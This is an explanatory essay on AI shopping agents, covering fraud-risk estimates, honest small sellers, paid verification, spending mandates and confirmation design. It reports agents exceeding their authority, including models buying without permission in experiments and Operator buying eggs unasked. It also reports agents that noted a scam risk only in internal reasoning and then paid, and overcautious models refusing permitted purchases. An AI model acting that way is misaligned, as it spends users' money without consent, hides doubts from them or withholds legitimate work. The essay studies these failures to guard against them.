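| What the agent finds | Share of frauds where this is true | Share of honest shops | Chance of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price a fifth below the market | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Nothing wrong on the shop's own pages | 70% | 95% | 7% |
| Domain registered four months ago | 80% | 15% | 29% |
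| Manufacturer's dealer list gives this web address | 1% | 30% | 1.3% |

For each row, the agent divides the first share by the second and multiplies the odds of fraud by the result. Once the agent has accounted for the low price, the chance of fraud is close to the 10% assumed in the earlier examples. The shop's own pages barely change this chance, because a careful fraudster's pages look fine too.

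The domain's age raises the chance of fraud to 29%. If no refund is available, the agent should buy from the unknown shop only if that chance is below 20%, so if it had to stop checking here, it should pay $400 at the established shop. Finding the shop on the dealer list then reverses the decision, because a fraudster can't easily get onto the list. If the shop isn't listed, the chance of fraud rises only to 37%, since most honest small shops wouldn't be listed either. The agent should then buy elsewhere and tell the user why: "This shop's website is four months old and I couldn't confirm who runs it."

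If the user pays by credit card, the refund rate assumed earlier raises the break-even point to about 49%, so an agent that counted only the user's expected loss would buy even at 37%. That calculation leaves out the refund's cost to the card company, the money the fraudster keeps, and whatever else a fraudulent checkout can steal. DoppelCart's pages, for example, sent card numbers and one-time bank codes to the criminals while the customer was still typing.

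### Refusing honest small sellers

At a 29% chance of fraud, 71 out of 100 such shops are honest. If the only alternative is to buy without further checks, refusing all 100 is right for the user because it avoids $9,280 in losses and gives up $5,680 in savings. But 71 honest sellers each lose a sale, which the user's calculation leaves out, and the established shop gains from this. An agent that takes a few more minutes to check the dealer list can clear about 21 of those 71 shops while letting through less than one fraudulent shop on average.

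Multiplying the odds row by row is also unfair to new shops, because it assumes that the findings are independent among honest shops. A shop that opened in August has a young domain, few reviews and no place on a dealer list, all because it is new. An agent that counts these as three separate warnings will greatly overestimate the chance of fraud. It should count them as roughly one and look for evidence that a new but honest business could have, such as an owner who previously ran another shop.

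Vague or missing terms are also weak evidence of dishonesty. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found contradictory information at three of the four large brands they examined in full, including a starting price lower than any price on offer for the dates. One site's product data had unfilled template text in place of the product's name. An agent could easily mistake the same error on a small shop's website for a sign of a hastily built fake.

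Trust scores from checking services often don't settle whether a seller is honest. ScamAdviser, which rates websites from 0 to 100, scored 42% of 14.7 million domains between 11 and 79. Kotzias and colleagues required more evidence even for sites that scored 10 or less. They dropped popular sites and those flagged by fewer than two security tools, which left about a fifth of the low scorers. The dropped sites weren't necessarily honest, but an agent that refuses every low scorer is acting on less evidence than the researchers required.

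A seller loses one sale when a shopper unfairly distrusts it, but if millions of people use the same model and that model wrongly flags the seller, it could lose most of its agent-driven sales and might never learn why. Makers could limit the damage by testing their agents on real small shops as well as on scams. ScamWorld includes only 53 legitimate sites, which is too few to tell us much about how often agents wrongly flag unusual but honest businesses.

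### Paying for verified information

If honest sellers can't prove their honesty cheaply, better evidence might be worth paying for. In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose a market in which a shopping agent buys facts about a product or seller for small sums. New payment systems for software make it practical to charge a fraction of a cent per fact.

In the main example, an agent looks for a used car under £9,000. It pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for fuller records that include tyre and brake measurements. It pays other companies small fees to check for theft, unpaid finance and past write-offs. It puts down about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car is still a candidate. For a £15–£35 engine belt, the agent caps its spending on checks at a few pence. It might pay £0.03 for a certified profile of the supplier, with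 its dispute rate and reviews from confirmed buyers. These prices are illustrative, and nobody has tested the market.

Ventirozos and Shardlow argue that sellers with good products could safely reveal more, and would no longer have to compete through adverts and inflated ratings. Sellers could also tell from the payments which buyers are serious. Reviewers would lose standing and earnings if later events contradicted their reviews.

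They list several objections to their own proposal. Sellers and reviewers could collude, or fraudsters could create many fake reviewers. A seller could offer only favourable records. The facts an agent buys would also reveal what its user wants and perhaps how much they would pay, so a seller could raise the price. And large companies can more easily afford audits and certificates, so the market might shut out the small honest sellers it is meant to help.

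Charging for information also doesn't guarantee that it's true. A fraudulent espresso shop could sell a forged delivery record for three pence and keep the money, so only information from someone independent of the seller would help. Payment companies are an obvious source because they record which websites each merchant ID has served, and they could add how often the merchant's customers dispute payments. A reliable record of this kind would be worth dollars to someone buying the $320 machine, so a charge of a few cents would hardly matter. But agents would have to consult it, and the two models in ScamWorld that could have consulted outside sources never did.

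## When an agent may pay without asking for confirmation

Suppose an agent has checked that the shop selling a $320 espresso machine is on the manufacturer's dealer list, read the refund terms, and learned that the user would accept a refurbished machine. The agent now has good reason to think this is the right purchase, but it may still lack permission to buy the machine.

A confirmation tells the agent whether the purchase is right, because a user who sees the wrong colour will refuse, and it also authorises the agent to spend the money. Value of information measures only what the agent learns from the answer. The surer the agent is of that answer, the less it learns by asking, so an agent that relied on this calculation alone would stop asking once it was confident enough. But knowing what a user likes doesn't give the agent the right to spend the user's money, just as a friend who knows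 the user's taste perfectly still needs permission to use their card.

### Groceries, a surprise and one dollar too much

A user has bought the same $60 of groceries every Sunday for a year, and the agent is 99% sure they want them again. If an unwanted order wastes $15 of food, asking first saves at most $0.15 on average, far less than the $2.11 cost of interrupting the user for an answer in the earlier examples. On that calculation, the agent should place the order. But if the user has always placed the order themselves and the agent has only kept the shopping list, the agent doesn't have permission to pay. It can get permission for all later orders by asking once, "Shall I place this order every Sunday, up to $70?"

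A user has $100 in birthday money from their parents and tells the agent to choose a present for the user and keep it secret until it arrives. The agent is unsure what the user would like, so it could learn a lot by showing them the item first. But that would spoil the surprise, and the agent already has authority to spend up to $100. It should buy something the user can return, without asking them to confirm the item.

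In the third case, the user has authorised up to $350 for the espresso machine, and shipping brings the total to $351. The agent is 99% sure the user would pay the extra dollar, so the information it would gain by asking is worth about a cent. But it still has no authority to spend more than $350. It can look for cheaper shipping or ask the user to approve the extra dollar.

An agent should not exceed a spending limit without permission, even by a dollar. The limit protects the user partly against the agent's own misjudgements, so it works badly if the agent can set it aside on its own judgement. Counting unauthorised spending as a harm worth, say, $50 doesn't solve this, because the agent would still overspend whenever it thought the benefit was larger. Shops could also learn how far over the limit agents will go and price accordingly. The rule may seem pedantic, since people choose round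 numbers without much thought and a sensible human assistant would probably pay the extra dollar. But a user who wants some flexibility can grant it in advance ("$350, or $360 with shipping") and stay in charge of the limit.

### Do agents stop when they should?

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested whether agents respect this distinction. They took shoppers' recurring concerns from online reviews, such as shoes that fit badly, and wrote a purchase for each with five favourable conditions: the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the concern, the shopper could return the item, the price was well below their limit, and the shop had plenty in stock. They then changed one condition at a time. They did the same for hotel bookings.

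Sixteen models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several small open models, chose how far to go with each purchase. An agent "committed" if it put the item in the basket or went further, and 97% of commitments in the main run reached checkout or purchase. The user's standing instruction had five versions, ranging from "if there is any doubt, ask me before purchasing" to "don't bother checking with me."

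| Clothing purchase | Agents that held back, most cautious instruction | Agents that held back, most permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 66% | 3% |
| Product information missing or contradictory | 100% | 60% |
| Final sale, no returns | 92% | 17% |

The agents were therefore much more likely to ignore a no-returns rule than a gap in the product information. Results for hotels were similar, and agents held back in only 10% of decisions on non-refundable rooms under the most permissive instruction. When the product information was weak, a warning of low stock made agents more likely to buy, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 40 for a single model. The experiment didn't test whether agents can tell real urgency from a sales tactic, because the only cue was that the item was low in stock and likely to sell out.

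Price mattered little until it passed the user's limit. Under the three more permissive instructions, agents committed 91–99% of the time whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit. At 20% over the limit, such as $420 against a limit of $350, they committed in 0.4% of cases. Shimizu and colleagues didn't test a price just over the limit, such as $351, where an agent might be more likely to make an exception.

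When the only change was that the seller had no rating, Gemini 3.1 Pro never committed to the purchase, while the least cautious models committed at least 93% of the time. The agents also bought 89% of the items described as a poor match for the shopper's taste, so they weren't reliable about preferences either. In 60% of the commitments based on weak product information, the model had itself marked the information as missing or contradictory. Similarly, some agents named a risk on a scam site and then paid.

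Fifteen people played the shoppers and judged how far the agents should have gone in 270 cases, choosing between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Even when everything was favourable, they allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgements and wanted a confirmation in 33. Nearly everyone wanted to confirm final sales. Elsewhere they often disagreed, and all the raters gave the same answer in only 20% of cases.

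When told to complete the purchase, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate.

Some of this may not be overreach. The agent was told that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want to hear from it unless truly necessary, which sounds like permission. A user who writes "don't bother checking with me" has presumably allowed more than the fifteen raters did, yet the human judgements stayed the same however the instruction was worded. But the user wrote it before anyone knew that the item was a final sale, and probably didn't mean to cover that. The raters also came from the researchers' own network, and nobody was spending real money. Two of the raters were authors, though leaving them out hardly changed the results.

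The researchers also tried having a second, cheaper model check the product information before each commitment. This prevented every commitment based on weak information. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had always confirmed. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the test cases stated plainly whether the information was there. The second model checked only the product information, so an agent could still buy a well-described coat that the user couldn't return.

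### How much people say they will delegate

In January 2026, the consultancy Accenture surveyed 25,590 people online in 16 countries, a survey that Shimizu and colleagues cite. It found that 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, such as negotiating deals, resolving complaints, renewing subscriptions and reordering, to an agent acting strictly on instructions. Only 9% would let an agent complete a purchase by itself (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026, *Talk to my AI agent*). The survey also found that 32% would let an agent choose what to buy, provided, according to Accenture's summary, that they make the payment themselves.

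In answer to a separate question, the same share, 74%, said they would trust their own AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Together with the 9%, this suggests that many people can trust an agent's choices and still want to approve the payment. Accenture advises companies on this kind of technology, so it has little reason to understate people's interest in it.

Even for familiar purchases such as groceries and household supplies, only 8.6% of respondents were open to fully autonomous buying, compared with 12.5% for services such as insurance and utilities, and 7.0% for travel. An agent therefore can't assume that it may place a repeat grocery order without asking. But 31% said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, so these figures could rise as people gain experience.

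Gartner (2026), a research company, also found that consumers want help comparing prices and narrowing choices but want to make the final decision themselves. In its survey of 846 US consumers, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before, or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the task less fulfilling. In their written answers, they often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while they kept the final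 say.

Travel came last for autonomous buying in Accenture's survey but near the top for automation in the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues. People in the experiment allowed automatic purchase in 50% of their judgements about hotels and 25% of those about clothing. The questions differed, which probably explains much of the conflict. Someone asked about "travel" may imagine a family holiday, while the hotel cases stated the price, the cancellation terms and the guest's main concern. A developer therefore shouldn't use a survey to set the rules for a whole category. The agent should ask for confirmation by default, and the minority who want autonomous buying should be able to choose it.

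### Should agents always confirm?

The simplest policy is for the agent to ask the user to confirm every purchase. The argument for this policy assumes that payments are hard to undo, that users catch mistakes when asked, and that confirming takes little effort. A bank transfer or a non-refundable flight is hard to undo, but a room booking with free cancellation is much easier. Still, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a payment will be hard to undo, since refund rights vary and users have to do the work of claiming them.

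The second premise is only partly true. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Eleven of 34 people approved a $25 airport lounge pass and 12 of 34 approved $12 of travel insurance, neither of which they had requested.

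Some of the people who approved the travel insurance may have liked the idea of having it. An unrequested purchase is authorised if the user knowingly approves it, so these approvals aren't all mistakes. No real money was at stake either. But the earlier experiment on shopping advice is harder to explain this way, because people accepted 39% of the recommendations that broke their own stated requirements.

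As for the third premise, each approval takes little time if the user is already at the screen. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or eight seconds each, which is worth about 4 cents at $20 an hour. But approvals also take attention, and Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that past a certain number, extra requests use up attention the user will need for the dangerous one.

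Most of the evidence on how people handle permission requests comes from coding tools, where an agent may ask permission for dozens of commands in one session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 93% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve approval.

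*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. One request showed a routine-looking command for running a script but not what the script would do. Because these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often approval works.

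Shoppers may well review requests better than programmers do. A purchase request names a product and a price, which most people understand more easily than a command, and few people buy something every few minutes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete things, and people may treat payments with similar care. But Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea that fewer requests are enough to make people careful. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent people only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People in that group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than those who saw all 18 actions.

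The informational benefit of a confirmation therefore depends on how many mistakes the user catches. Suppose one in 20 proposed purchases is wrong and each wrong one costs $60. If users catch 60% of them, as in Yan's experiment, a confirmation saves $1.80 on average. That easily justifies a tap from someone at the screen, but it is less than the $2.11 cost of an interruption. If users grow careless and catch only 20%, the average saving falls to $0.60.

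Even a careless approval authorises the payment, so someone who approves a purchase on their phone will struggle to call it unauthorised later. Frequent confirmations can therefore leave users responsible for purchases they barely looked at, which benefits the company that runs the agent.

### Granting permission in advance

A confirmation authorizes a payment and lets the agent check what the user wants. With a mandate, the user grants authority once, within limits, and the agent then asks only when the answer would be worth the interruption.

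For the Sunday groceries, asking for confirmation every week means 52 interruptions a year, which cost about $110, while unwanted orders cost about $8. A mandate that lets the agent pay without asking costs $2.11 to set up, so the user is about $100 better off with one, even counting every unwanted order. The advantage nearly disappears if the user is always at the screen on Sunday evening, because confirming then costs $5.72 a year and saves $4.68 if the user catches 60% of the unwanted orders.

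But people find it hard to write such rules. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. For spending money, 31 of 35 people chose "ask", so the agent still had to check with them. Those 31 were more willing to approve the requests than people who had set no rules. Of the 31, 19 approved the lounge pass and 19 approved the insurance. The experiment doesn't show why. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected, but they reported no more control than the other groups did.

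"Spending money" is probably too broad a category for a useful rule, since it covers both the milk and the lounge pass. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule for the user to accept. The user's acceptance matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. Even after a user has approved 20 grocery orders, an agent should propose a mandate and wait for the user to accept it before paying without confirmation.

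An agent could also try to learn which automatic purchases each person would allow. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements were enough to predict their answer correctly in 79% of new cases for the median person. However, always predicting the person's most common answer was right 68% of the time on average. When the researchers' best method overall predicted that someone would allow an automatic purchase, it was right only about 65% of the time. A prediction that the user would give permission is still a guess about what they want, so an agent can use it to decide which mandate to suggest, but not as permission to buy.

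Writing the user's limits into the agent's instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. When the researchers gave each model a short list of a person's rules, purchases the person hadn't allowed fell by 35 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro still bought in 11% of the cases where the rules didn't allow it, and the worst model did so in 48%. The rules also made the models too cautious, raising the share of permitted purchases they failed to make from 15% to 36%. For hard limits such as a price cap, it is safer to have the payment system refuse any payment that exceeds the limit, whatever the model decides.

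### How payment systems record a mandate

A payment system can enforce a mandate only if it can read the limits and verify that they came from the user. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides technical rules for this. Google developed it and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association. The alliance is developing it further alongside Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard and Google.

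AP2 links two records, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate for how it pays, and each has a matching receipt. If the user is present, they approve the finished basket. According to an earlier description of AP2, the user's cryptographic signature then covers the exact items and price, so any later change can be detected. The Payment Mandate also shows the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

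According to Google, version 0.2 added payments for when the user is absent, such as buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. Eco, a payments company, summarises how these work. The user signs "open" mandates in advance that contain limits instead of a finished basket. The limits can cover:

- which sellers and items are acceptable
- the budget and the range of amounts
- which payment methods the agent may use
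- the dates, and how often the agent may repeat the purchase

Each open mandate also contains a key that identifies the agent, so a different program can't use it. The specification recommends the shortest expiry date that still lets the agent finish. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in the details and signs with its own key. A payment company can then compare the $351 total with the $350 limit and refuse the payment without guessing what the user would have wanted.

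Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent. That is useful in a dispute, but the record may not make clear what the user consented to. open-experiments' *AP2 Integration*, an unofficial project page that uses an earlier version's terms, gives a sample mandate: "Buy concert tickets under $500, close to stage." It names one ticket seller, requires refundable tickets, sets an expiry date and turns off confirmation of the basket. Software can check the seller and the date, but it can't easily check whether row 15 is close to the stage. The sample also leaves out how many tickets to buy and whether the $500 is for each ticket or for all of them.

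More precise fields would settle the number of tickets, but some questions can't be settled in advance. The Sunday grocery order may meet every limit even in a week when the family is away. An agent can fill a permitted basket with poor choices, or treat a $350 limit as a target when a $280 machine would do. If the mandate doesn't restrict sellers, a fraudulent shop can meet its terms as easily as an honest one. A signed record of a broad mandate may also hurt the user in a dispute, because it shows they agreed to terms loose enough to cover the purchase.

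A good mandate is narrow and specifies when the agent must check with the user. A mandate to buy an espresso machine, for example, might allow one purchase by Friday, for up to $350 including shipping, from any of three named shops, if the shop accepts returns. It would also require the agent to ask before buying a refurbished machine.

### What products do, and a dozen eggs

Most consumer products still require the user to confirm payments. ChatGPT Wallet requires confirmation for every purchase, and OpenAI's version of a mandate is still at the planning stage. Google's protocol allows payments while the user is absent, but its own shopping products may not offer them.

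An agent can break a confirmation rule if nothing else enforces it. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025 and said it should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. The next month, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought him a dozen for $31.43 without asking.

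Fowler's request authorised Operator only to search for eggs. He may have wanted eggs, though hardly at that price, but even certainty about that wouldn't have given Operator permission to buy them. A confirmation screen would have let him refuse. A $10 spending limit enforced by the payment system would have blocked the purchase even after the agent failed to ask. The fingerprint or face scan in ChatGPT Wallet gives similar protection because the agent can't perform it for the user.

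### What a useful confirmation shows

If a confirmation is to inform as well as authorise, the user has to be able to spot a mistake in a few seconds. For the espresso machine, it could show:

| Part | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Espresso machine, black, refurbished | Wrong model, colour or condition |
| Total | $345, including $25 for shipping and tax | Fees added at the checkout |
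| Seller | Name and web address; "you haven't bought here before" | A shop the user knows to avoid |
| Refund terms | Return within 14 days; postage about $25 | A final sale |
| Remaining doubt | "I couldn't find its height, so it may not fit under your shelf" | Whatever the agent failed to establish |

Agents are most likely to leave out the last row. On the scam websites, agents that had noticed a risk usually mentioned it only in their internal reasoning, where the user wouldn't see it. Without that row, a confirmation for a doubtful purchase looks the same as one for a safe purchase. The row should probably come first on the screen, and the agent should include it only when it has a real doubt, because users would soon skip a standard warning on every order too.

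A confirmation should also point out where the purchase differs from the request. Yan's participants saw each action and the amount in plain language, and 47 of the 109 who were asked about the lounge pass still approved it. Adding "You didn't ask for this" might have changed some of their minds. For the machine at $351, the agent should write "$1 over your limit" so the user doesn't have to remember the limit.

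The user needs more answers to choose from than yes and no. Salerno and colleagues recommend that coding tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, and shopping agents should do the same. Someone who refuses the $320 machine may want a different shop, a new machine instead of a refurbished one, or no machine at all. If the agent can't tell which, it will either give up too early or offer another refurbished machine.

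For actions that the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which they can cancel. This would suit a hotel room with free cancellation, but only if the user has already authorised the booking, because a user who never saw the countdown hasn't agreed to anything by failing to cancel.

For a surprise present, the agent can show only the total and the refund terms, and hide the item and the seller's name until the parcel arrives.
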